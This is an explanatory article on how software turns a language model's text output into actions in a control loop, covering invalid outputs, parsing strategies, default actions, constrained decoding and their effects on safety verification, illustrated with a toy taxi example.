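# Invalid action outputs from language models used as controllers: parsing, default actions and safety guarantees

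## How a model's text becomes an action, and how it can fail to

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats until it stops. When a language model is used as a controller, its text determines what another system does next. That system might be a web browser, a household robot, a game of chess or a simulated taxi.

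A taxi can't act on text directly, so ordinary software reads the model's output and turns it into one of the few commands the taxi accepts. Usually the output is LEFT and the command is LEFT. Sometimes the output names no command, a command the taxi doesn't have, or one that it can't carry out right now. The software then chooses the action using a programmer's rule. This matters most when somebody has proved the system safe, because the proof may cover either the model alone or the model combined with the rule, and these are different systems.

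### States, actions and policies

One turn of the control loop goes like this. Software reads the state of the environment, meaning everything about the situation that bears on what happens next, and writes it into a prompt. The model produces an output. A parser, the code that maps the output to an action or reports that it cannot, does its work. The environment carries out the action and moves to its next state, and the loop begins again. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, give the example of a taxi with less than a tenth of its fuel left. The prompt asks whether to drive to the gas station or on to the passenger's destination, and the answer fixes where the taxi is one step later. (Some robot controllers skip words and emit tokens that stand directly for movements. The loop has the same shape.)

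The standard mathematics for such a loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In the version that Gross and colleagues use it is a tuple

M = (S, s₀, Act, Tr, rew, AP, L).

S is a finite set of states, s₀ the initial state, and Act a finite set of actions. Tr is the transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state given a state s and an action a. The reward function rew assigns a number to each state-action pair, which matters for training a controller but hardly at all for checking one. AP is a list of labels such as "empty", and L records which labels hold in which state, so that one can ask for the probability of ever reaching a state labelled "empty". Markov means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

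Tr is a partial function, and that technicality carries a lot of weight here. For some pairs of state and action it has no value at all. The available actions in s are the ones for which it has a value:

Act(s) = {a ∈ Act : Tr(s, a) has a value}.

An action outside Act(s) has no next state, good or bad, because the MDP defines transitions from s only for actions in Act(s).

The running example is a taxi that drives along a line of positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, with a fuel station at 0. A state is a pair (position, fuel), and the taxi starts at (2, 3), which means position 2 with three units of fuel. Its actions are LEFT, RIGHT and STAY. LEFT and RIGHT each change the position by one and use one unit of fuel, while STAY changes nothing. LEFT in state (2, 3) therefore leads to (1, 2) with probability 1. Reaching the station ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish. When the tank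 is empty, STAY is the only available action. The taxi should avoid having an empty tank anywhere but at the station.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The simplest kind is memoryless and deterministic, a function π: S → Act that always gives the same action in the same state. Applying a policy to an MDP removes all choices and leaves the induced Markov chain, which consists of the states the policy can reach and the probabilities of moving between them. For the policy "LEFT whenever there is fuel", the taxi's chain goes from (2, 3) to (1, 2) to (0, 1), where the episode ends, and every step has probability 1. Chains can branch even under a deterministic policy, as in Frozen Lake, a test problem in which an agent crosses ice and a step goes in the intended direction only about a third of the time.

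The definition requires a policy to give an action in every state. A rule that misses even a few states is not a policy and does not induce a Markov chain.

### The composition

How does a program that maps text to text become a function from states to actions? By having something bolted on at each end. Gross and colleagues, whose tool checks such controllers against formal safety requirements, write the result as

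π(s) = O(f(I(s))).

The innermost function, I, is the state encoder, which turns the state into a prompt. For the taxi, I(2, 3) might be a short text giving the position, the fuel and the location of the station, followed by an instruction to answer with LEFT, RIGHT or STAY. The model f maps this prompt to an output string, which the parser O maps to an action.

Any of the three pieces can spoil the policy on its own. The encoder is the easiest to overlook. In Gross and colleagues' taxi problem, the state includes the passenger's location and destination, but the prompt includes only the taxi's coordinates and fuel. Two states that differ only in these passenger details therefore produce the same prompt, and so the same action, because the later steps cannot recover what the encoder leaves out.

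The middle piece, f, has to be a function, with one output per prompt. Language models normally pick each token at random from their probabilities, so Gross and colleagues fix the random seeds to force the same output every time. That works for a model on one's own machine. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, point out that models behind a provider's interface can vary even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness. They instead write the policy as a probability that depends on the whole history h of past actions and observations, since most deployed systems put that history into the prompt.

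Their parser differs too. It maps text either to an action or to a failure symbol, ⊥, which other software then has to resolve, typically with a default action or a retry. The formula becomes

π(a | h) = the probability that the parser returns a, when the model receives h.

The probabilities of all the actions sum to 1 minus the probability of ⊥, the result for an unparseable output. If one output in fifty is unparseable in some situation, the action probabilities sum to 0.98. A policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so the remaining 0.02 has to be assigned to some action, and the model's output does not determine which.

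Gross and colleagues' notation hides this gap, because their parser O resorts to "a predefined default action or raises an error" when it finds no valid action, so π looks complete. Both notations can describe the same software, but the one with ⊥ makes it easier to count how often ⊥ occurs before other code replaces it.

The executed policy, the one that acts on the environment, combines the state encoder, model, parser, retries and default action. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of spatial puzzles, likewise attributes the policy to the complete configuration around the model rather than to the model.

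The formula has another limitation because O receives only the output string. It can check whether LEFT belongs to Act, but not whether LEFT belongs to Act(s), which depends on the state s. Either the parser must also receive the state, or code on the environment's side must handle actions that exist but are not available. In Gross and colleagues' stock-trading problem, for example, the prompt states that SELL is legal only for an agent that holds stocks, and that any illegal choice counts as HOLD. The prompt cannot enforce this rule, so code with access to the number of stocks must turn an illegal SELL into a HOLD.

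### Something always fills the gap

If the parser returns ⊥, the environment cannot advance, because Tr has no entry for ⊥. The program must still do something, even if it only crashes.

Designers handle invalid outputs in very different ways. *MINDGAMES* (2026), an arena in which language models play social and strategic games against one another, has a separate rule for each game. In its three-player version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player chooses between cooperating with the others and betraying them, an invalid response becomes "cooperate". In the word game Codenames, a player loses a turn for a malformed action that the rules class as non-fatal, but forfeits the game for an illegal clue. In Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, a player loses after two invalid responses in a row, but isolated ones do not accumulate towards a loss.

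In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), a model gets three attempts at a legal action or move and loses the game if all three fail. The code in *EMHO* (2026), which studies the software around robot-like agents in simulated homes, responds to an invalid navigation output with the action number −1, a note that the previous action was not executed, and a list of valid alternatives. In a block-swapping puzzle from Ge and colleagues, an illegal action leaves the board unchanged but still uses up one of a limited number of steps. Their benchmark dates from September 2026 and includes GPT-6 Astra, so benchmarks of stronger models still need such a rule.

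In an MDP, doing nothing is a choice like any other. STAY leads to a next state, and whether that state is good depends on the problem. Staying put carries no penalty for the taxi, but a real car that receives no new command keeps rolling.

Ending the episode amounts to a jump to a final state in the MDP, and a human still has to decide whether that state counts as safe. If the MDP wrongly gives a crash no next state, the crash can't lead to a bad state, and a controller that crashes on every input passes every safety check that tests only for bad states.

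### Kinds of invalid output

A response can fail because its text does not parse as an action or because the action is inadmissible in the current environment (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026, *RewardFlow*). Dividing these two kinds of failure further is useful because the remedies differ.

The output may be sensible but name no action, as in "The taxi should head for the station." It may also be empty. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes responses that end after two or three tokens with no content, mostly after the model has received the result of a tool. It also describes refusals, which arrive as successful responses rather than errors, so code that checks only for errors will pass a refusal to the parser as if it were an answer.

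A model's output may name several actions. "LEFT leads to the station and RIGHT leads away from it" is clear to a human reader but contains two action names. For their search tasks, Feng and colleagues prompt the model to give either a search query or a final answer and warn it against giving both. Whether an output with two names is a failure depends on the parser. A strict parser returns ⊥, while one that takes the first match returns LEFT here and would return RIGHT if the two clauses were swapped.

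The output may reach a token limit and stop partway through. Every request to Anthropic's API sets a maximum length, and a response that reaches it can end inside an unfinished tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. The documentation recommends repeating the request with a higher limit. The API reports why generation stopped, but code that ignores this report may execute a wrong action. For example, if the output is cut off at "RIGHT leads away from the station, so", a parser that searches for action names will find only RIGHT, which is the wrong action.

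When the parser extracts no action from an output, for any of these reasons, the output is malformed.

Other outputs parse correctly but name an out-of-vocabulary action, meaning one that the environment does not have. Gross and colleagues introduce their taxi as a vehicle that must decide whether to move, refuel, or pick up and drop off a passenger, but the action set they then define has six members (four directions, pick up, drop) and no "refuel". If a model answered REFUEL when the tank was low, the choice would be sensible, but the taxi could not carry it out.

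An unavailable action is one that the environment defines but the agent can't take in the current state. Feng and colleagues give an example from ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents navigate by typing commands. The agent types "go to cabinet 1" and arrives there. When it types the same command again, the environment replies "Nothing happens." A fixed list of permitted strings would not have caught this error, because the same string worked one step earlier. In the toy taxi example, the equivalent is choosing LEFT when the tank is empty.

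An action's arguments can also be out of range. In the swapping puzzle of Ge and colleagues, the model picks a cell by row and column, on a five-by-five grid at the harder level. An output with row 7 has the right format and the right kind of action, but the cell is not on the board. This case needs no separate term. If every filled-in command counts as a separate action, "row 7, column 2" is out of vocabulary. A cell on the board that shares neither row nor column with the blank is unavailable at the harder level, since the rules there forbid that swap. The boundary between the two categories depends on how Act is defined, and the choice of definition matters little as long as it stays the same.

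Malformed outputs, out-of-vocabulary actions and unavailable actions together make up the invalid outputs.

The literature does not always divide failures this way. *MINDGAMES* counts missing actions, wrong formats and broken rules all as invalid actions. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) classifies by cause, calling an action hallucinated when it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history or the current observation. An agent that misreads the history and repeats a purchase may still issue a well-formed, available command. Which code runs next depends only on whether the output is valid, whatever its cause.

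### Valid but unwise

In state (2, 3), RIGHT is a valid action but a poor one, because it takes the taxi away from the station and burns a third of its fuel. The parser should still pass it on.

Chess makes it easy to measure the difference between an invalid action and a bad one, because engines can grade legal moves. Kolasani and colleagues record invalid actions and illegal moves separately from the quality of moves. They define a blunder as a move that lowers the estimated chance of winning by 30 percentage points or more. Such a move can still pass every check that a parser or a rulebook could apply. GPT-4.1-mini blundered in 31.3 per cent of its turns and o4-mini, at medium reasoning effort, in 4.2 per cent. These models date from 2025, so the rates are now of historical interest.

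Format errors can be a small share of a model's mistakes. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents sort objects into bins on a shared table, with each agent holding half of the clues. They labelled the mistakes of a small Llama model trained for the game. In the setting where agents could both ask for and volunteer clues, and actions were not checked before execution, 0.19 per cent of 6,704 steps had a format error. In 8.34 per cent, the agent tried to take an object from a bin that did not contain it, which is an unavailable action. Another label, for misunderstanding the placement rules, applied to 28.22 per cent. A step can have several labels, so these shares cannot be added together. A better parser could have helped with very little beyond the format errors. However, one trained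 model in one game is weak evidence for any general ratio, and the ratio could easily be different for an untrained model with a stricter output format.

Invalid outputs are a different problem from valid but bad actions, not a lesser one. When the taxi drives right because the model output RIGHT, the model chose the bad action, and an analysis of its choices will find it. When the output is invalid, the taxi carries out an action that someone wrote into the software beforehand, quite possibly with little thought, and an analysis of the model's choices will not find it.

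### The taxi at position 1

The taxi starts again at position 2 with three units of fuel. The encoder writes the prompt, the model outputs LEFT, and the parser returns LEFT. This first move, which the model chose, takes the taxi to position 1 and leaves it with two units of fuel.

The encoder writes a second prompt, which differs from the first only in its two numbers. The state is (1, 2), with the taxi at 1, one step from the station at 0. This time the model outputs "The taxi should head for the station". A person would understand this as LEFT, but a parser that looks for the words LEFT, RIGHT and STAY finds none of them and returns ⊥. The MDP has no entry for ⊥, so it doesn't specify what the taxi does next.

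## Parsing the output: exact matching, extraction and repair

The output "The taxi should head for the station" counts as malformed only because the parser searches for three particular words. A more lenient parser might return LEFT. The failure rate therefore depends on both the model and the parser, and a programmer can lower it by changing only the parser.

A parser can return the action selected in the text (a correct extraction), ⊥ (a rejection), or an action not selected in the text (a wrong extraction). Software can count, log and react to rejections. But if the parser wrongly extracts RIGHT, the taxi drives right and the log records RIGHT, with no sign of an error.

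### Exact matching

The strictest parser compares the whole output, or one fixed line such as "Action: LEFT", with a list of permitted strings. It rejects everything else, including "Left", "LEFT." and "I choose LEFT". It almost never extracts the wrong action, because the model would have to select one action and output the permitted string for another.

ARC Prize's documentation page *LLM Agents* describes a reference agent for its benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. The agent removes surrounding spaces from the model's response and forwards the rest. An empty response, extra commentary or an unknown action name raises an error that ends the game.

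*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), a study of coordination games between language models, is nearly as strict. Its engine requires JSON, a standard text format built from named fields, and prompts the model once more if the response isn't JSON. If the second response also fails, the engine flags the round and the study excludes it from its statistics. The engine never infers an action from keywords. This works because an experiment can drop a round. The controller of a moving taxi needs an action at every step, so its designer must handle each rejected output with a retry or a default action.

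### Searching for an action name

Most parsers search the text for something that looks like an action. The usual tool is a regular expression, a compact formula that describes a set of strings. ARC Prize offers a sample parser built on this one:

(RESET|ACTION[1-6])

The parser takes the first match anywhere in the response, so it now accepts "I choose ACTION3". But it also extracts ACTION1 from "ACTION1 would lose, so ACTION3", although the model ruled that move out. From "No need to RESET; use ACTION2" it extracts RESET, which restarts the game or level. In both cases the agent continues with the wrong action, whereas strict parsing would have stopped it with an error.

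If nothing matches, the parser picks a random action other than RESET. The accompanying advice calls this falling back to a "safe action", but the code doesn't check whether the action is safe or available. According to ARC Prize's *Actions* documentation page, the available actions vary by game, and only RESET is valid once a game is over. The sample function receives only the response text, so it can't check which actions are available. After a game over, an unreadable response always produces an action that the server refuses, because the random draw excludes RESET.

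The function also has smaller flaws. The expression doesn't match ACTION7, which is usually an undo in the games, so a correct request for it leads to a random draw. So does "action3" in lower case. ACTION6 needs a pair of coordinates, but the function returns only the name. The worst flaw for anyone measuring failures is that the function returns random actions in the same form as extracted ones, so the calling code can't tell them apart. ARC Prize advises developers to log bad responses, but the sample doesn't do it. People copy teaching code like this, though nobody should judge the benchmark by it.

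Taking the last match instead gives the right action for "ACTION1 would lose, so ACTION3" but the wrong one for "ACTION3, because ACTION1 would lose". The evaluation code of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with options A to J, uses a last-match rule as its final fallback. *ABCD* (2026) reports that the code first looks for "answer is" followed by a letter, and accepts a standalone letter from A to J if all other rules fail. A and I are also English words, so the fallback would record "I am not sure" as option I.

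Structured output narrows the search for an action, but the parser must still choose when a response contains several candidates. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), a poker simulator tries to read the whole response as JSON and otherwise takes the first JSON object it finds. If a model drafts a "call" object, reconsiders and ends with a "fold" object, the simulator takes the call. Parsers can also misread numbers. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a widely available script for grading mathematics answers, which treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so a German "1.000", meaning a thousand, becomes 1. An action that includes a quantity could be misread in the same way.

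A hand-written synonym table is a safer way to accept inexact output, because it errs only where an entry is wrong for the environment, and a programmer can check each entry. For example, the parser in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) turns both "north" and "up" into "move-north".

### Stray markup and invented continuations

Language models also produce text unrelated to the choice of action. Han (2026), in *WebFovea*, found that the success of some tasks depended on whether this text was removed. WebFovea is an agent that looks up information on live websites. At each step, the model (Claude Opus 4.6 throughout) sees screenshots and writes one "Thought" and one "Action", and the surrounding software carries out the action in a browser.

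Sometimes the model continued past its action and wrote the rest of the episode in the same reply, including invented responses from the website and a final answer. In one case the agent submitted such an answer at its first step, without having seen the data. WebFovea now keeps only the first Thought and Action from each reply.

Han's rule, like ARC Prize's, takes the first match. That is right here because everything after the first labelled action responds to a web page that doesn't exist. In free reasoning, the first action named is often a candidate that the model later rejects. Han's rule avoids this problem because the label "Action" separates the choice from the deliberation.

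The other fault was that the model occasionally appended a chat-template token, a marker for where a turn begins or ends, to its action. When the action was to type text into a form, the marker was typed too. A statistics portal searched for the literal string, marker included, and returned no results. The model's reasoning identified the problem, but the model kept producing the marker until it had used up its 40 steps, probably because each reply was added to the history in its next input.

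Such an output is still a valid action, such as "type this text", but its argument is contaminated, so a count of parsing failures misses it. Han found contamination in 15 of 305 episodes. Of the 13 he could score, 12 failed, a success rate of 7.7 per cent against 41.7 per cent for clean episodes. The comparison is observational, and harder tasks may give the model more chances to go wrong. The fix strips the markers and any stray markup after the action, but keeps one pair that belongs to the agent's notation for screen positions.

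Rejecting contaminated output can do damage as well. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on software repair tasks. The server that turned its tokens into tool calls sometimes read a stray marker as part of the tool's name, and the agent software correctly replied that no such tool existed. The marker was not visible to the model, which attributed the error to its own use of the tool and in one episode stopped trying to read a file it needed. When corrupted replies were instead discarded and resampled before the model received any error message, the share of tasks solved rose from 42 to 64.64 per cent.

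### The most similar permitted action

Another approach compares meanings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|).

The parser computes the similarity between the model's output and each permitted action, and returns the action with the highest value. The method dates from early 2022, when language models were used to write plans for VirtualHome, a simulated household. Their phrases rarely matched the simulator's commands, and translating each phrase into the closest command made far more plans executable. Human judges also found a trade-off between executability and correctness.

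Without a minimum similarity, this parser matches every output to an action, even "I can't decide" or an apology. Setting a minimum is only of limited help, because cosine similarity largely tracks topic, and opposites share a topic. Tosun and Ezerceli (2026) built a dictionary of synonyms from 15 million Turkish words and phrases, and report in *Beyond Cosine Similarity* that embeddings can't reliably separate synonyms from antonyms and that a higher threshold often fails to keep opposites apart. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that a sentence and its negation also tend to get similar vectors. A controller using this parser could therefore turn the wrong way, because the parser may confuse LEFT with RIGHT or match "do not turn right" to RIGHT.

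Matching by embedding similarity wouldn't help when a model controlling a taxi outputs "head for the station" instead of an action such as LEFT. The correct action depends on where the station is, and the embedding of the word LEFT doesn't encode that.

### Repair by a second model

A second language model can read the first one's output and report the action in it. *Promptception* (2025), a study of multiple-choice tests, tries a regular expression first and then asks GPT-4o mini for the most likely intended answer. A model handles negation and outputs that name several actions far better than a regular expression does, but it can itself produce invalid output or invent an answer.

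*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) used a Qwen 3 model as a parser and checked it against human annotators, with a kappa of 0.94 (1 would be perfect agreement). The parser still occasionally extracted wrong values, and the study statistically corrected its averages for these errors. This wouldn't help a controller, because correcting an average afterwards doesn't undo an action taken on a wrong value.

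Using a language model as a fallback parser can also make results worse. In *Noise or Nuance* (2025), a system that used language models to fill in a database scored 0.283 with regular expressions alone, but 0.152 with a language model as a fallback whenever the expression found nothing. One hypothesis in the paper is that the rejected responses were mostly bad answers, so rejecting them had helped. This is one ablation on one task, but the explanation is plausible because a model that fails to follow the format may well have failed to solve the problem too.

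The second model has to guess the direction if its only input is "The taxi should head for the station". If it also receives the taxi's prompt, it can work out that the station is to the left, but it is then choosing the action itself, and anyone who verifies the controller has to verify both models.

Repair can be much more limited. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), which tests language models in games against opponents, the parser repairs broken JSON only if it contains exactly one complete field for the final action, so the recovered action is always one that the model wrote. One set of conditions needed 24 such repairs in 5,000 decisions.

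### What leniency costs

Suppose a strict parser accepts 900 of 1,000 outputs, all correctly, and rejects 100. A lenient parser accepts those 100 too but misreads 20 of them. The visible failure rate drops from 10 per cent to zero, but the controller now takes a wrong action in 2 per cent of all decisions, with no error reported.

Whether this is an improvement depends on costs. Let p be the share of wrong extractions among the newly accepted outputs, C_w the average cost of a wrong action, and C_r the average cost of a rejection, including whatever the system does next. If a correct action costs nothing, the lenient parser is better when

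p × C_w < C_r, or p < C_r / C_w.

In the example p is 0.2, so leniency is better as long as a wrong action does less than five times as much harm as a rejection. For a taxi that can wait a moment and ask again, C_r is tiny and the parser should be strict. The sample parser's approach looks more reasonable in a game where a rejection forfeits the match and a bad move only weakens the player's position.

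The visible failure rate does not include p or C_w. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that play video games, reports an invalid action rate that counts outputs that fail its parsing and rule checks. This measure is sensible, but a wrong extraction that passes the checks lowers the rate.

Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, show that a low rate of unparseable output can accompany a high rate of silent errors. They trained small models to turn pizza orders into structured data in six formats and sorted the results into correct, silently wrong, unparseable and refused. With JSON, a model of 0.8 billion parameters produced unparseable output for 0.3 per cent of orders and a wrong but well-formed order for 14.9 per cent. With a format made of plain words, the figures were 4.6 and 4.5 per cent. Anyone who counted only unparseable output would have picked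 JSON. The experiment shows that the rate of unparseable output is a poor guide to the rate of silent errors, but it doesn't show that lenient parsing causes silent errors, because these came from the model.

Silent errors are also harder for the model to catch. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error from a tool as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8 per cent. Those faults were in tools, not parsers, but a parser that silently changes LEFT to RIGHT also leaves the model without an error message to react to. The model receives only the resulting state, such as a taxi at position 2.

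### Testing a parser

A parser can be tested without running the environment. The tester collects raw outputs from the actual model and prompt, and a person labels each output with the action it selects, or with "none" if it selects no action. The tester then runs the parser on the same outputs and counts correct extractions, wrong extractions and rejections separately. Any action extracted from an output labelled "none" counts as a wrong extraction.

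Ordinary outputs are mostly easy to parse, so the test set also needs negations, outputs that name several actions, and text copied from the prompt or the environment. Six cases for the taxi are enough to tell four parsers apart. The "only match" parser returns an action if the text names exactly one.

| Output | Label | Exact match | First match | Last match | Only match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
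| LEFT | LEFT | LEFT | LEFT | LEFT | LEFT |
| RIGHT wastes fuel, so LEFT | LEFT | ⊥ | RIGHT | LEFT | ⊥ |
| LEFT, because RIGHT wastes fuel | LEFT | ⊥ | LEFT | RIGHT | ⊥ |
| Do not go RIGHT | none | ⊥ | RIGHT | RIGHT | RIGHT |
| The options are LEFT, RIGHT and STAY | none | ⊥ | LEFT | STAY | ⊥ |
| The taxi should head for the station | LEFT | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| **Correct / rejected / wrong** | | 1 / 5 / 0 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 4 / 1 |

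The first-match parser rejects only one output, but three of the five actions it returns are wrong. The exact parser rejects five outputs, and two of those rejections are right because the model selected no action in those outputs. Handpicked cases like these show what kinds of errors a parser makes, but estimating how often it makes them requires a random sample of real outputs.

Some papers have partly checked the accuracy of their answer extraction. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) manually checked 500 responses and reports that extraction succeeded in 98.7 per cent, with false positives in 0.9 per cent. The most common cause of failure was contradictory answers within one response. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) examined 160 responses that its improved extractor for Korean still rejected and found a valid answer in only two, so a more lenient extractor would have gained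 almost nothing there.

Results for one model don't carry over to another. Most models in *ABCD* followed the expected answer format in over 95 per cent of outputs, but two DeepSeek models did so in about 70 to 80 per cent. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the failure rate of regular expressions on multiple-choice tests ranged from zero to 98.7 per cent, depending on the model and the test. A change of model therefore requires a new labelled set.

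Saved outputs also make it possible to compare results before and after a parser change. Han replayed 7,705 recorded steps through WebFovea's new marker-stripping code, which changed all 551 contaminated steps and none of the 7,154 clean ones. The result for the clean steps is more reassuring, since a repair that alters clean actions would be worse than the fault. But a replay tests each step in isolation. If the parser had returned a different action at step 3, the agent would have seen a different page at step 4, and that page was never recorded. *Beyond Successful Play* therefore treats games played with a corrected parser as separate runs and doesn't patch the old ones.

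## Constraining generation so that only valid actions come out

Constrained decoding acts while the model is producing tokens, rather than on finished text as a parser does, and blocks every token that can't lead to a permitted output. If a taxi's permitted outputs are LEFT, RIGHT and STAY, the model can't produce "The taxi should head for the station", because no permitted output starts with "The".

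### Blocking tokens

The designer first has to define the permitted outputs. Three actions fit in a list. For longer outputs, designers use a grammar (rules for building strings) or a schema, which names the fields of a JSON object and the values each field may hold. Each token then takes four steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. An incremental parser, which can read unfinished text, works out which tokens still leave a way to complete a permitted output.
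3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is the mask.
4. The software divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token.

If u is the text so far and t is a permitted next token, then

P_mask(t | u) = P(t | u) / Z.

Suppose the model's vocabulary splits LEFT into "LE" and "FT". The mask allows "LE" as a first token, then only "FT", then only the end-of-text token. Choosing "LE" therefore settles the action, because the mask leaves one option at each later step.

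Software that constrains generation needs the probabilities of all tokens, which is why *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) ruled out services such as OpenAI's. OpenAI has since begun to enforce JSON schemas itself, an option that Tam, Wu and colleagues tested in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024). Speed is less of an obstacle than it was. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports throughput close to that of free generation, although the software must first preprocess each grammar for each vocabulary. Designers can also constrain robot policies by masking their movement tokens.

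### Scoring whole actions

With a short list of actions, the model doesn't have to write anything. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) introduced SayCan, which chooses skills for a robot from a fixed list. Its software takes the probability that the language model assigns to each skill's description, given the instruction, and multiplies it by an estimate of whether the skill is possible right now:

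score(skill) = P(description | instruction) × P(skill possible | state).

For a taxi with an empty tank, the model might assign a probability of 0.7 to LEFT and 0.1 to STAY. LEFT is impossible, so its score is 0.7 × 0 = 0, and STAY is chosen with a score of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A mask built from a fixed list of actions has no such factor for whether an action is currently possible. A known weakness of using the model's probability is that long descriptions tend to score lower than short ones, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1.

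Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and reward, uses a similar mask. The controller is usually a neural network that outputs one numerical score per action instead of text. Before turning the scores into probabilities, the software replaces the score of each action unavailable in the current state with a huge negative number, which makes its probability zero. The software also applies the mask during training, and *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) shows that the resulting learning signal is still correct. In the paper's experiments, the common alternative of penalizing each invalid action scaled badly, and some agents trained this way struggled to find even their first reward.

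*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) identifies another problem with training without masks. When an agent learns to avoid an action in states where it is invalid, the network's shared features also make the action less likely in states the agent has never visited, including ones where the action is valid. For example, a taxi agent that learns not to choose LEFT when the tank is empty could also become less likely to choose it when the tank is full.

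Designers usually add a mask to a language model only after training. A language model may also need several tokens to name one action, whereas a reinforcement learner selects an action in a single masked choice.

### The missing "I cannot tell"

Suppose the taxi's model gives probability 0.90 to "I cannot tell", 0.04 to LEFT and 0.06 to RIGHT. The mask removes the first output, which leaves a total probability of Z = 0.10. LEFT then has probability 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4, and RIGHT has 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6. Anyone who reads only the masked numbers will conclude that the model mildly prefers RIGHT. If the software always takes the most probable token, the taxi turns right.

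The mask reduces the measured rate of unparseable outputs from 90 per cent to zero, but it gives the model no new information about the route.

Z still provides the warning, and the software computes it anyway, so a designer can log it and treat a decision with a very low Z as a failure. A low Z is ambiguous, though, because Z also drops when the model can identify the right action but is likely to begin its answer with "The taxi should". Adding CANNOT_TELL to the permitted outputs is a cleaner remedy. When the model outputs it, other software must decide what the taxi does, but the log shows that the model didn't choose a direction.

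### When the first token decides too much

A household robot might have two permitted commands, "open fridge" and "take milk". The model starts with "open" with probability 0.6, but then continues with "fridge" only 1 per cent of the time and nearly always produces "open window", a command the environment doesn't have. It starts with "take" with probability 0.4 and completes "take milk" 90 per cent of the time.

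Both first tokens can lead to a permitted command, so the mask does not change their probabilities. After "open", it forces "fridge". The robot therefore opens the fridge 60 per cent of the time, although the unmasked model would output that command with a probability of only 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. Conditioning on validity, which means generating freely and keeping only the valid outputs, would give "open fridge" a probability of 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.36), or 1.6 per cent.

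| Output | Free generation | Token mask | Conditioned on validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| open fridge | 0.006 | 0.600 | 0.016 |
| take milk | 0.360 | 0.400 | 0.984 |
| anything else | 0.634 | 0 | 0 |

Park, Wang and colleagues (*Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, 2024) showed the same distortion in a real model. They prompted Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, and about 90 per cent of its unconstrained outputs did. When they imposed a grammar that permits only 00000 and five-digit strings beginning with 1, only 30 per cent of the outputs ended in 1. This happened because the model was about as likely to begin with 0 as with 1, and after a 0 the mask allowed only 00000.

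Their correction weights each token by c, the probability that a free continuation from that point turns out valid:

P_aligned(t | u) is proportional to P(t | u) × c(u, t).

In the household example, c is 0.01 for "open" and 0.9 for "take", but an ordinary mask treats both as 1. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, prove that masking is exact only when c is the same for every permitted token. They measure the error as a total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the household example, the distance is 0.58. With Qwen3-8B and sets of 3 to 24 permitted JSON strings, about the size of many controllers' action lists, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. It reached 0.996 for strings of balanced brackets, which the model almost never completed correctly on its own.

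Computing c is hard because it depends on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from repeated samples, starting with the ordinary mask. If the first sample is "open fridge", the algorithm lowers c for "open" to 0.01 because the mask removed 99 per cent of the probability after "open". The probability that the next sample starts with "open" is then 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.4), or 1.5 per cent. Once the algorithm has also sampled "take milk", this probability reaches the correct value of 1.6 per cent.

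ASAp needs many more samples when outputs are longer. On some of Park and colleagues' programming tasks, the distribution had barely improved after 2,000 samples. A controller usually needs only one answer to each prompt, and ASAp's first sample is no better than one from plain masking.

Several later methods balance accuracy against computation in other ways. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) compares how far methods back up after an invalid token. A mask backs up to just before the error, ASAp returns to the beginning, and the paper's own method picks a point at random, favouring recent tokens the model was unsure about. *TreeCoder* (2025) describes two more options. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of partial outputs and occasionally resamples it, while Markov chain Monte Carlo repeatedly revises a complete output. These methods eventually approach the right distribution,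 but Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) object in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* that the early samples can be badly biased and that the user cannot tell when to stop.

Parys and colleagues' own method generates freely, discards invalid outputs, and records which beginnings can't lead to a valid one. Every output it accepts, including the first, exactly follows the model's distribution conditioned on validity. But the method discards much of what it generates, and when it generated test files for software, 70 to 95 per cent of attempts still failed after 100 samples.

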